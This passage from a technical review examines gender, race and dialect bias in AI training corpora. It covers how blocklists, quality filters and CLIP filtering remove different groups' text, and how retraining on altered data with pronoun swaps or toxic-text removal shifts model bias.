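Auditors can't simply translate an English list of gendered words into Spanish. Every Spanish noun has a grammatical gender, including the words for tables and ideas, so most of the masculine and feminine words they counted would not refer to people. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) instead gave a language model one sentence at a time, with a few worked examples. The model listed the nouns and pronouns, marked which ones referred to people, and gave the grammatical gender of each.

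In four Spanish datasets, the ratio of masculine to feminine words for people was between 4 to 1 and 6 to 1. In English translations of the same texts, the ratio of male to female words was between 1 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. Part of the difference arises because Spanish uses the masculine plural for mixed groups, so *doctores* can include women. Derner and colleagues count this as underrepresentation of women, and point out that current guidelines favor naming both genders. Someone who disagrees would want a separate count for mixed groups. The method can also overcount women, because *persona* is feminine even when the person is a man.

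Accounts of the same events in two languages gave very different ratios, so a difference in ratio between a Spanish and an English corpus may have little to do with which people they mention. This matters when ranking corpora in several languages by bias.

### Who the filters remove

Developers filter out most raw web text before training. Besides blocklists, they use toxicity classifiers, which drop text scored as abusive, and quality classifiers, which drop pages that don't resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Language filters drop text that doesn't seem to be in the target language. An auditor can measure each filter's effect by running it over the same text and comparing removal rates between groups.

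The C4 blocklist was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues found that it removed 42% of the documents classified as African-American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned. Counts by Deas and colleagues from before and after the same blocklist was applied imply a loss of 37% for African American Language. Both sets of figures depend on the unreliable dialect classifier, but the gap between groups is so wide that labelling errors alone probably don't explain it. The blocklist also changed the mix of dialect features in the remaining text. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering and much rarer afterwards.

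Among identity terms, words for sexual orientation were the most strongly associated with removal by the blocklist, as measured by pointwise mutual information (PMI). Only about 31% of the removed documents belonged to clusters of mostly sexual content, and others were about medicine, law or politics. In a small sample of removed pages, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive. Most of the sampled pages were therefore what the blocklist was meant to catch, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

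A newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested the same blocklist alongside three other filters. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those with transgender terms and 48.5% of those with cisgender terms. For women and men, the rates were 61.4% and 47.3%. These rates don't show how often the blocklist would remove an average sentence about a transgender person, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged. A list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender mentions (5.7%), because it had no slurs aimed at transgender people.

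Two students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because automatic systems disagreed on them. These are likely to be harder cases, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text could be quite different.

Quality filters remove far more text than blocklists do, and they can affect groups differently. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a list of people from Wikidata and measured how much of the text naming them each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans.

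| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

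Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most holds for the blocklist and one of these toxicity classifiers, but both quality filters removed more text about men. Women were about 21.5% of the people named before filtering. By a rough calculation from the table, the blocklist would lower their share to 21.2%, and the Reddit-based filter would raise it to 24.7%. A strongly biased filter that removes little text can change women's share less than a mildly biased one that removes nearly half.

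Quality filtering seems to reduce the representation of African American Language the most. Deas and colleagues found the dialect in about 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, roughly a thirtieth of the share. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep White Mainstream English.

Lucy and colleagues compared how filters treat pages by different kinds of writers, setting each scoring filter to remove roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A quality classifier modelled on the one for GPT-3 removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. When set to keep only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, it kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Its "quality" score largely measured how closely a page's topics resembled those in the reference collection. Pages from less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but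 scores had no significant link with a country's wealth. The researchers were surprised that individuals' pages were filtered out less often than organisations' pages. One set of simple rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages.

Region mattered more for language filters. CLD2, a language identification tool, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from English-language sites in Eastern Asia as from those in Northern Europe, though it removed only about 5% of pages overall. Topic explained some of the difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a cluster about equipment, which scored low everywhere. But Asian pages still scored lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. The tools had trouble with local names and with pages that mixed English with another language or repeated the text in translation.

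For image datasets, developers instead use CLIP to score how well each caption fits its image, then discard the pairs with low scores. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets, and kept the top 30%. The filter removed captions with LGBTQ+ terms more often than captions with other identity terms, even though nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive content. English captions made up 35.5% of the raw sample and passed 48% of the time, so they would make up about 57% of the filtered data.

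In 11,000 images with a single face, commercial software labelled 42.1% more people as men than as women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of the group that was already smaller. Men's share of the faces rose only from 58.7% to 62.1%, and their pass rate was just 3.8 percentage points higher than women's. The filter did not always favour the larger group. When the researchers sorted faces by race using CLIP's own representations, images in the Black group passed most often, followed by those in the White group and then the Asian group.

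All these audits test one filter at a time, but developers apply several in sequence, so an earlier filter may already have removed a page that a later one would catch. Stranisci and Hardmeier also found that developers have become less open about their filters. Of the 55 technical reports they surveyed, many recent ones described the filtering vaguely or not at all, so outsiders often can't reproduce it.

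### What a word list misses

Some identity terms have other meanings. Hong and colleagues dropped "black" and "white" from their analysis after finding that captions with those words mostly described clothes. Dodge and colleagues avoided "Black" in their sentiment comparison for a similar reason. Their pattern for heterosexual people also matches "straight", which usually describes lines and roads.

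Term lists also miss relevant passages, and these omissions are harder to detect than false matches. Writers seldom mention that someone is white or heterosexual, just as they seldom specify "female nurse", so a low count for those terms doesn't mean that such people are scarce in the corpus. A text can also insult a group by innuendo, without naming it. Auditors can find false matches by reading a random sample of matches, as Deas and colleagues did. To find what a list has missed, they have to read text that it didn't match, where relevant passages may be very rare.

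### Whether a count matters to a model

Even an accurate count of the data may not predict what a model learns, because a developer may train on some sources several times and skip others, and counts of direct pairs miss indirect associations. In LAION-400M, direct counts predict much of the gender bias of models. But for a language model trained on hospital notes, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) reports that 21 of 32 statistically significant associations between patients' race or ethnicity and the model's descriptions of them contradicted the pattern in the notes. The proportion was 12 of 15 for Black patients and 3 of 9 for Asian patients.

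The paper concludes that most of the bias arose in the model. This is tentative, because the audit covered only 32 associations. ClinicalBERT also started from a model already trained on other text, so some of its associations may instead have come from corpora that the audit didn't cover. Either way, someone who had counted only the hospital notes would have predicted the wrong direction about two times out of three. Finding out whether a corpus behaves more like LAION-400M or more like these notes requires testing a model trained on it.

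## Studies that compare a corpus with the model trained on it

If models copy the frequencies in their training data, the concepts that are most skewed in a corpus should also be the most skewed in the model trained on it. Researchers test this by choosing a list of concepts, such as occupations, and measuring the skew of each one in both the corpus and the model's output. For example, women might be 10% of the people in the corpus's images of plumbers and 5% of the plumbers the model generates. Researchers then plot each concept as a point, with the corpus figure on one axis and the model figure on the other.

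These studies usually summarize the relationship with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. R² is the share of the model's variation across concepts that a straight-line fit to the corpus figures explains. Neither number depends on how steep the line is or where it starts. A model that showed half the corpus's share of women for every concept would still have r = 1. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of amplification to find out whether a model is more skewed than its corpus, and they don't all use the same one.

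This method only works when the developer has published the corpus, so most of the evidence comes from a few open models that are now several years old.

### Gender in CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Girrbach and colleagues used the gender labels from their audit of LAION-400M to compare the dataset with two kinds of image model. They took words from two published lists of social categories, which include roles such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the dataset. This left 2,261 words from the larger list and 356 from the smaller one. For each word, they selected the images that had the word in their caption and showed only women or only men, then calculated the share that showed women.

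CLIP doesn't draw anything. It turns images and texts into vectors, or lists of numbers, and training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together. The researchers therefore measured whether the vector for a concept was closer to pictures of women or to pictures of men:

d(c) = [mean cos(x, c) − mean cos(y, c)] / s.

Here c is the concept, x runs over a set of images of women and y over a set of images of men. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The standard deviation of the similarities over all the images is s. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.26 with the images of women and 0.23 with the images of men, and s were 0.03, d would be +1, a strong female association.

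The correlation between d(c) and the share of women in the data was 0.84 with test images from LAION-400M, and 0.75 and 0.80 with two other image sets. The two lower figures seem the better guide to how CLIP handles new images, since it had already trained on images from LAION-400M. The R² values ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and the pattern held across 12 CLIP models. Correlations were lower for the smaller word list, probably because it has more adjectives that often describe things other than people.

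For Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the researchers used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the concept. They generated 742,000 images, 100 per concept from each of two versions, and kept those that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender. The correlation between the share of women in these images and in LAION-400M was 0.80 for both versions (R² of 0.63 and 0.64). Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the researchers expected to have a similar mix of concepts.

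The two measurements weren't fully independent, because one of the models that labelled examples for the LAION-400M gender classifier also labelled the generated images. If it tended to label anyone in an apron a woman, both measurements would contain the same error and agree because of it. This probably matters little, because the human check of the classifier found no confusion between men and women.

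The same comparison for race and ethnicity was inconclusive, because too few captions paired the concepts with people who weren't white. In a sample of 100 images, the standard error for a group that makes up half of the people is 5 percentage points, a tenth of the group's share. For a group that makes up 2%, it is 1.4 points, or 70% of the share. Errors that large can hide a real relationship, so the result is not evidence that models fail to pick up racial bias from data.

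### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison for text. They used Dolma, a mostly English corpus of three trillion tokens, and OLMo 7B, an open seven-billion-parameter language model trained on Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and looked for gendered words in the same sentence as the occupation.

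They then had the model and two adapted versions of it write about each occupation, using 23 prompts and four decoding settings, with 50 responses for each combination. That multiplies to about three million responses, although the paper gives the total as over 16 million. The researchers counted a text as female only if all its gendered words were female, and discarded texts with mixed or no gendered words.

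Only 28 of the 220 occupations leaned female in Dolma. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. Women were scarcer in the corpus than in the US workforce. Figures for single occupations can be unreliable because the list includes words such as "model", "conductor" and "principal", which often don't refer to a job.

The base model's output correlated strongly with Dolma under every type of prompt and decoding setting, but women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the corpus. Women's share was higher than in the corpus for the two adapted versions, OLMo 7B SFT, which was fine-tuned on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct, which then had further preference training. The table shows the difference between women's share of each model's output and their share of Dolma, in percentage points.

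| Sector | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, physical and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| All occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The increases were very uneven. Dolma's figures imply that women's share was about 19% in architecture and engineering and 13% in construction. Adding the changes for Instruct gives about 70% and 23%, so the gap grew from 6 points to 47. The adapted models' outputs included many more women but still portrayed manual trades as men's work, and they correlated only moderately to weakly with Dolma.

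Adaptation may not explain all of this change, because the prompts changed too. The base model received the beginnings of sentences, such as "The engineer works", while the adapted models received requests, such as one to describe a specific person who is an engineer. Asking for a personal profile might itself produce more descriptions of women. Thaler and colleagues also didn't examine the data used for adaptation. Newer open models make that easier. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) uses a version of Olmo 3 because its base model and fine-tuning data are both public, so researchers can check whether a bias was there before fine-tuning.

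The decoding settings and the type of prompt together explained only 2.2% of the variation in women's share for the base model, 2.7% for SFT and 0.7% for Instruct. These small percentages can still fit the prediction that lowering the temperature makes an existing skew larger, because most of the variation comes from differences between occupations, which leaves little for anything else. If women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points, 2.2% of the variance would still allow typical shifts of about 3 points. A lower temperature should also raise women's share in some occupations and reduce it in others, and these changes partly cancel in an analysis of the overall share. The effect is probably real but smaller than the 8-point rise in the toy model.

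### Measuring amplification

Thaler and colleagues measured amplification as the average change in women's share:

average of (G − T),

where T is women's share for an occupation in the corpus and G is their share in the model's output. This shows whether women became more or less common overall, which isn't the same as whether stereotypes became stronger. Take a corpus in which 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers are women, and two models that trained on it:

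| | Nurses | Engineers | Average change in women's share | Average change in distance from 50% | Gap between the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 80% | 20% | – | – | 60 points |
| Model A | 70% | 10% | −10 | 0 | 60 points |
| Model B | 95% | 5% | 0 | +15 | 90 points |

Model A shows a lower share of women among both nurses and engineers than the corpus does, but the gap between the two jobs is no wider. Model B exaggerates both stereotypes, but its average change in women's share is zero because the rise for nurses cancels the fall for engineers.

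Thaler and colleagues also report the average distance from equal shares, which was 25 points in Dolma and 35 in the base model's output. That looks like better evidence of stronger stereotypes. But 192 of the 220 occupations didn't lean female to begin with. A uniform drop of 8.5 points would move those 192 further from equal shares and most of the other 28 closer, which would raise the average distance by roughly

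8.5 × (192 − 28)/220 ≈ 6 points.

More than half of the 10-point rise could therefore come from a general shift towards men. The rest may come from stronger stereotyping or from differences in how the two measures count gendered words.

The distance measure can also hide changes. It was 25 points for Instruct, the same as for Dolma, although women's share had risen by 27 points on average. The distance stayed the same because many occupations had moved from leaning male to leaning female. The safest practice is to publish both shares for every occupation, so readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

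### Prompts that don't resemble captions

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) report that the share of women falls from 25% in a generator's training pictures of engineers to 10% in its output. They argue that this drop is mostly not amplification, although it looks like a clear case of it.

They studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion and the LAION images it had trained on. For each occupation, they compared 500 training images with 500 generated images for each of four prompts. They defined amplification as

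|G − 50| − |T − 50|,

with both shares in percent, and left out occupations that leaned female in one set and male in the other. The average was 12.6 points, so the model seemed far more skewed than its data.

The captions explain much of this, because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". In the training data, captions stated the person's gender for 68% of the images of female mechanics and 30% of those of male mechanics. For engineers, women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions stated gender, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't. A prompt such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" doesn't mention gender, so the model's images should be compared with the second group, whose share of women they matched. The loss argument predicts this, since captions with and without gender words are different contexts.

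Other details in the captions matter too. Training captions containing "president" referred to heads of companies, charities and sports associations, but when prompted with the word, the generator depicted heads of state, often American ones. The researchers therefore also selected the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt, and finally used the training captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
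|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it should, because a caption that says "female mechanic" largely determines the gender in the model's output. When the researchers counted only captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05, which is still 84% lower than in the first comparison.

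After matching, 1.1 points of amplification remained for "A photo of the face of" an occupation, but 8.7 remained for "A portrait photo of" one. Wording could also reverse the majority gender. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, and "A photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. A tester who used only one of these prompts could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

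A user who asks for pictures of an engineer gets about 10% women whether the model amplified the skew or inherited it. The distinction matters more to developers. If the model copies its captions faithfully, they could rewrite the captions to resemble real prompts, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest. It also matters to auditors, because an auditor who counted every picture of an engineer would have predicted 25% women.

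The same mismatch may affect the OLMo results. A writer who specifies "a female engineer" adds to the count of women in the corpus but has little effect on how a model continues "The engineer works". Thaler and colleagues didn't match their documents to their prompts, so part of the 8.5-point drop may come from the comparison rather than the model.

### Diseases and demographic groups

Most of these studies are about gender and jobs. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) looked instead at which groups a model associates with each of 89 diseases. They used the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text, and two families of language models trained only on it, Pythia and Mamba.

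In the corpus, they counted how often the name of a disease appeared within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. In the models, they scored ten kinds of sentence, such as one stating that patients with a disease are usually from a certain group in America. They then ranked the groups for each disease by both methods. To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is

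(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones.

The introduction states that the models' scores align with the corpus regardless of model size, but the results show much weaker alignment. Agreement on the top-ranked racial or ethnic group was generally poor. White people ranked first in the Pile for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models ranked Black people first for many of them. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the Pile for 86 diseases, but the models put Hispanic people in that place for almost all of them. The models and the Pile agreed mainly in ranking Pacific Islanders last. For gender, larger models followed the corpus less closely than smaller ones, which fits with the evidence that larger models rely less on simple word statistics. Agreement was no better for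 diseases that the Pile mentioned more often.

Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Chen and colleagues found it impractical to check whether "white" and "black" referred to people, so "white blood cells" near the name of a disease counted as a mention of white people. They also ranked groups by raw counts, so the ranking was nearly the same for every disease and mostly reflected how common each group word is in English. PMI would have corrected for this and might have revealed associations with particular diseases.

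They also compared the models with official US health statistics, which were available for 15 of the diseases. The correlation was close to zero, and the models usually agreed better with the Pile than with the statistics, especially for gender. This is some evidence that the models learned from how people write about diseases and not from who has them. For race, the comparison is less fair than it looks because the statistics are rates within each group. Indigenous people often had the highest rate, but a small group with a high rate can still get few mentions.

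*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* found that most of the model's associations contradicted the hospital notes, but this is weak evidence against a link between corpus and model. Every word frequency for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of only about 2,100 words, in which "confused" appeared once and "agitated" never did. The frequency of "agitated" was 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients. The model gave the word a lower probability for Black patients, which the audit counted as a contradiction, but a few more or fewer mentions would have reversed the difference in frequency. The paper's tables also list only 17 significant results, not 32.

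### What a correlation leaves open

Girrbach and colleagues summarise their result as co-occurrences predicting 60–70% of gender bias. This figure is an R², so it is a share of the variation in bias between concepts, not a share of the bias itself. The remaining 30–40% therefore does not measure how much bias the model added. A model could exaggerate every skew in its data by the same factor and still have an R² of 1.

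Some of the unexplained variation must be measurement error. Random errors in either measurement pull a correlation towards zero:

observed r = true r × √(a·b),

where a and b are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of each one's variance that isn't noise. If both were 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.80 would mean a true one of 0.89, and R² would rise from 0.64 to 0.79. Mismatches between prompts and captions would lower the correlation as well. Indirect associations are another likely cause. Allowing for a curved relationship added only one to three percentage points to the explained share. Choices about training may also matter, but testing them would mean training CLIP again from scratch. Nobody has yet worked out how much each of these contributes.

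Even when corpus counts correlate strongly with a model's behavior, they predict its behavior on individual concepts poorly. With an R² of 0.64, a typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6 of the standard deviation between concepts. If women's share varied between concepts with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a typical error would be 15 points. Corpus counts are therefore much better for finding the concepts most likely to be skewed than for estimating how a model will treat a particular concept, such as "engineer".

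It is also unclear which data caused the bias. Corpora from the same society tend to have similar stereotypes, so one corpus may predict the bias of a model trained on another. Stable Diffusion is a partial example. Its training data came from a different collection than LAION-400M, but counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. Researchers could test how specific the link is by checking whether an unrelated corpus predicts a model's bias as well as the model's own training data does.

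A base model can learn about society only through its training data, so the skew must still come largely from data. But it may come from indirect associations rather than the pairs the auditor counted, and other datasets can contribute too. Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with a version of CLIP whose training data isn't public, and Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate CLIP's influence from that of the LAION images.

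Finally, each of these graphs compares different concepts within a single corpus, so it can show that nurses lean more female than plumbers in both the data and the model. But a developer deciding whether to rebalance a corpus needs to know how much the female share of the model's nurses would change if the female share of nurses in the data changed by 10 points and nothing else did. Only retraining on altered data can measure that directly.

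## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test whether a skew in the data causes a skew in a model by training the model twice, with the skew in the data as the only difference. A correlation across occupations isn't enough to show this, because "nurse" and "plumber" appear in different kinds of text as well as with different pronouns. Comparing models trained on two different corpora isn't enough either, because the corpora differ in many other ways. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) defines the causal effect of a feature of the data as the measurable change in a model's behaviour after a controlled change to that feature. By this definition, a feature can be one of several causes, and the behaviour may persist after the feature is removed.

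Changing the training data while keeping everything else fixed is difficult. Both runs have to start from the same initial weights and, apart from the change, use the same documents in the same order. Even then, Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated identical runs, which they attribute to noise from spreading the training over many processors. Researchers therefore need several runs of each version to tell an effect from noise.

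This multiplies the computing time needed for training, which is already long. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report that training their family of open language models took from 510 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for the 70-million-parameter model to 72,300 for the 12-billion-parameter model. They decided against training the family from 25 different random starting points because it would have cost about $10 million. Researchers who want to test a change in the data usually run a smaller experiment. They either retrain a larger model over a short stretch of its data, starting from a saved copy called a checkpoint, or train a very small model from scratch.

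### Swapping pronouns late in training

Pythia was well suited to partial retraining because all its models were trained on public data in a known order and the researchers saved 154 checkpoints of each. Biderman and colleagues used it for what seems to be the first test of this kind on gender bias in a modern family of language models. They took the models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training, then repeated this last 7% of training on the same text with feminine pronouns in place of the masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. By their figures, retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model over 7% of its data would take roughly 2,300 GPU-hours, instead of the 33,500 needed for full training.

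They tested the resulting models on a revised version of CrowS-Pairs and an adapted version of WinoBias. In the WinoBias test, each model received a sentence about two occupations and chose "him" or "her" to replace one of them. A score of 1 meant that the model always chose the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 meant no preference.

Stereotypical choices became less common at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Scores on a general test of language ability barely changed. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn associations more strongly and so respond more when the associations in the data change. CrowS-Pairs scores fluctuated during training, and the researchers leave open whether the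 bias or the test was unstable.

The late text seems to have influenced the model much more than its share of the data would suggest. Suppose 20% of the pronouns near an occupation were feminine. Replacing the masculine ones with feminine ones in the last 7% of training would raise the feminine share over all of training to only about 26% (0.93 × 20% + 0.07 × 100%). A model influenced equally by all its training data would still have favored masculine pronouns. This fits the point Biderman, Khan and colleagues made in 2026 that data seen later in training has more influence.

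The swap was also crude, since every occupation in the altered text appeared with only feminine pronouns. If half the test sentences have a female stereotype, a model that always answered "her" would score 0.5, the same as a model with no bias. A score near 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped linking occupations to gender. The largest model fell below 0.5, which is harder to explain because nothing in the altered text linked mechanics to women more strongly than it linked nurses to women.

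### Rewriting documents about particular occupations

Nadkarni and colleagues made a more selective change, using two newer open models, OLMo 2 1B and 7B. They used WinoBias in something closer to its original form, as 783 pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. One pair consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". In both, the pronoun most sensibly refers to the developer, since the designer presumably made the design. A model that picks the developer for "he" but the designer for "she" is relying on a stereotype.

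The sentence that matches the majority gender in US employment figures is the pro-stereotype one, and the other is the anti-stereotype one. The measure of bias is the model's accuracy on pro-stereotype sentences minus its accuracy on anti-stereotype ones. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers selected the pairs in which the model was right about the pro-stereotype sentence and wrong about the other.
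2. They searched a short stretch of the training data for documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs.
3. They swapped the pronouns in those documents and retrained the model over the stretch. For majority-male occupations, they made masculine pronouns feminine, and for majority-female occupations they did the reverse.

They ran each version three times and compared it with runs on the original text.

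| Model | Training steps | Occupations | Biased pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 5,500–6,000 | Majority male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 5,500–6,000 | Majority female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2,000–2,150 | Majority male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2,000–2,150 | Majority female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The bias fell in all four cases, although the researchers changed less than 1% of the tokens. The 1B model was more biased overall, and its bias fell further.

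The runs on the original text were essential because the researchers had picked pairs on which the model made a particular error at one checkpoint, and some of those errors were due to chance. The measured bias on such pairs tends to shrink in any repeat run, even on unchanged data. The number of selected pairs doesn't measure bias. A model that guessed at random would get the first sentence right and the second wrong in about a quarter of the pairs, or 196 of 783, which is more than the number selected for either model.

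The method changed pronouns throughout each document, whether or not they referred to someone in the occupation. It therefore shows that pronouns in documents about an occupation affect the model, but not which pronouns matter most. The researchers tested the models early in training, right after the altered stretch, so the effect might fade by the end of training. Neither this experiment nor Pythia's shows the effect of a small change in the data, because both swapped all the pronouns they targeted.

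### What remains after removing direct pairs

Nadkarni and colleagues also used their method to study how models learn facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They chose facts that OLMo 2 first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint, went back to the previous checkpoint, and replaced every document between the two that mentioned both names in the fact. If the model had learned the facts only from those documents, its accuracy should have fallen to the baseline of always giving the most common answer for that type of question. Accuracy fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above that baseline, depending on the model and the stage of training.

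Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but these made up 17.3–43.7% of the documents, while those that mentioned both names made up 0.5–4.7%. In the opposite experiment, moving documents with both names earlier in training made the model learn more of the facts early, but not all of them.

The remaining accuracy may come from documents used earlier in training, or from chains of documents that each contain part of the connection. Finding the right documents is also difficult. Various search methods matched documents to questions, and the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each document in a sample contained enough information for a correct answer. GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% did, depending on the type of question and the search method.

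The same limit probably applies to stereotypes, as the theory of indirect association predicts, although they may not work exactly like facts. A developer who deletes the pairs an audit counted should therefore still test the model.

### Very small models as a testing ground

Training a model from scratch avoids the influence of earlier training data, but is practical only for small models. Trhlik and colleagues used a model trained on the small BabyLM corpus. Each training run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

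To check that the small model was a reasonable stand-in for BERT, the researchers debiased both models with about eight variants of existing methods that work after training, then compared the changes in bias and language ability. The small model's changes had a correlation of 0.981 with BERT's. The correlation was 0.796 for another BabyLM, which had gone through its corpus 1,500 times.

These figures are less impressive than they look. They come from canonical correlation, which finds the weighted combination of the two changes that agrees best between the models, and with so few methods it can be high by chance. Also, none of the methods changed the pretraining data. The main evidence that results transfer when the pretraining data changes is one experiment that reproduced the direction of a published result for RoBERTa, another BERT-style model, with about 800 times less computing.

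The main results for changes to the corpus were:

| Change | Effect on bias | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Add a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered term | Clear fall | Slower at first, then close to normal |
| Duplicate the same number of random sentences | Small fall | Similar loss |
| Swap references to gender and race at random, using a rewriting model | Larger fall than with swapped copies | Small gain |
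| Delete toxic sentences | Large fall | Small loss |
| Delete the same number of non-toxic sentences | Smaller fall than with toxic sentences | Similar loss |
| Rewrite toxic sentences with a large language model | Small fall | Small gain |

The control experiments in the second and fifth rows test whether bias fell because of the content added or removed, or only because the corpus changed size. Adding swapped copies made the corpus 59% larger, so the improvement might have come from the repetition. Deleting the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful might have reduced bias just by making the corpus smaller. In both cases, the control reproduced the small loss in ability but not the full fall in bias. The result for swapped copies also held across four random starting points.

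It is less clear why rewriting toxic sentences helped so little. The researchers suggest that the rewriting model, Llama 3.3 70B, may have brought its own style and biases into the corpus.

All the bias scores were intrinsic, averaged from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which tests whether a model prefers stereotypical continuations. The small models weren't capable enough for more demanding tests of behaviour. They also learned to fill in missing words, as BERT does, while most chatbots come from models that continue a text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using BabyLMs to find promising methods, then confirming those methods on larger models.

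### Whether to filter out toxic text

Bias fell when researchers deleted toxic sentences, which supports filtering, and developers still filter their data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content before pretraining, and plans for filters that target individual harms. But audits of C4 found that filters can remove some groups' own writing. Longpre and colleagues also reported in 2023 that filtering out toxic text made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that simple filtering leaves a model unable to handle unsafe inputs.

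In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct experimental case for keeping toxic text in pretraining data. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts, so that 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then applied several methods for making the trained models less toxic.

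One of these methods, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model generates text. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. It compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and models trained on data with 10% 4chan text.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
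|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
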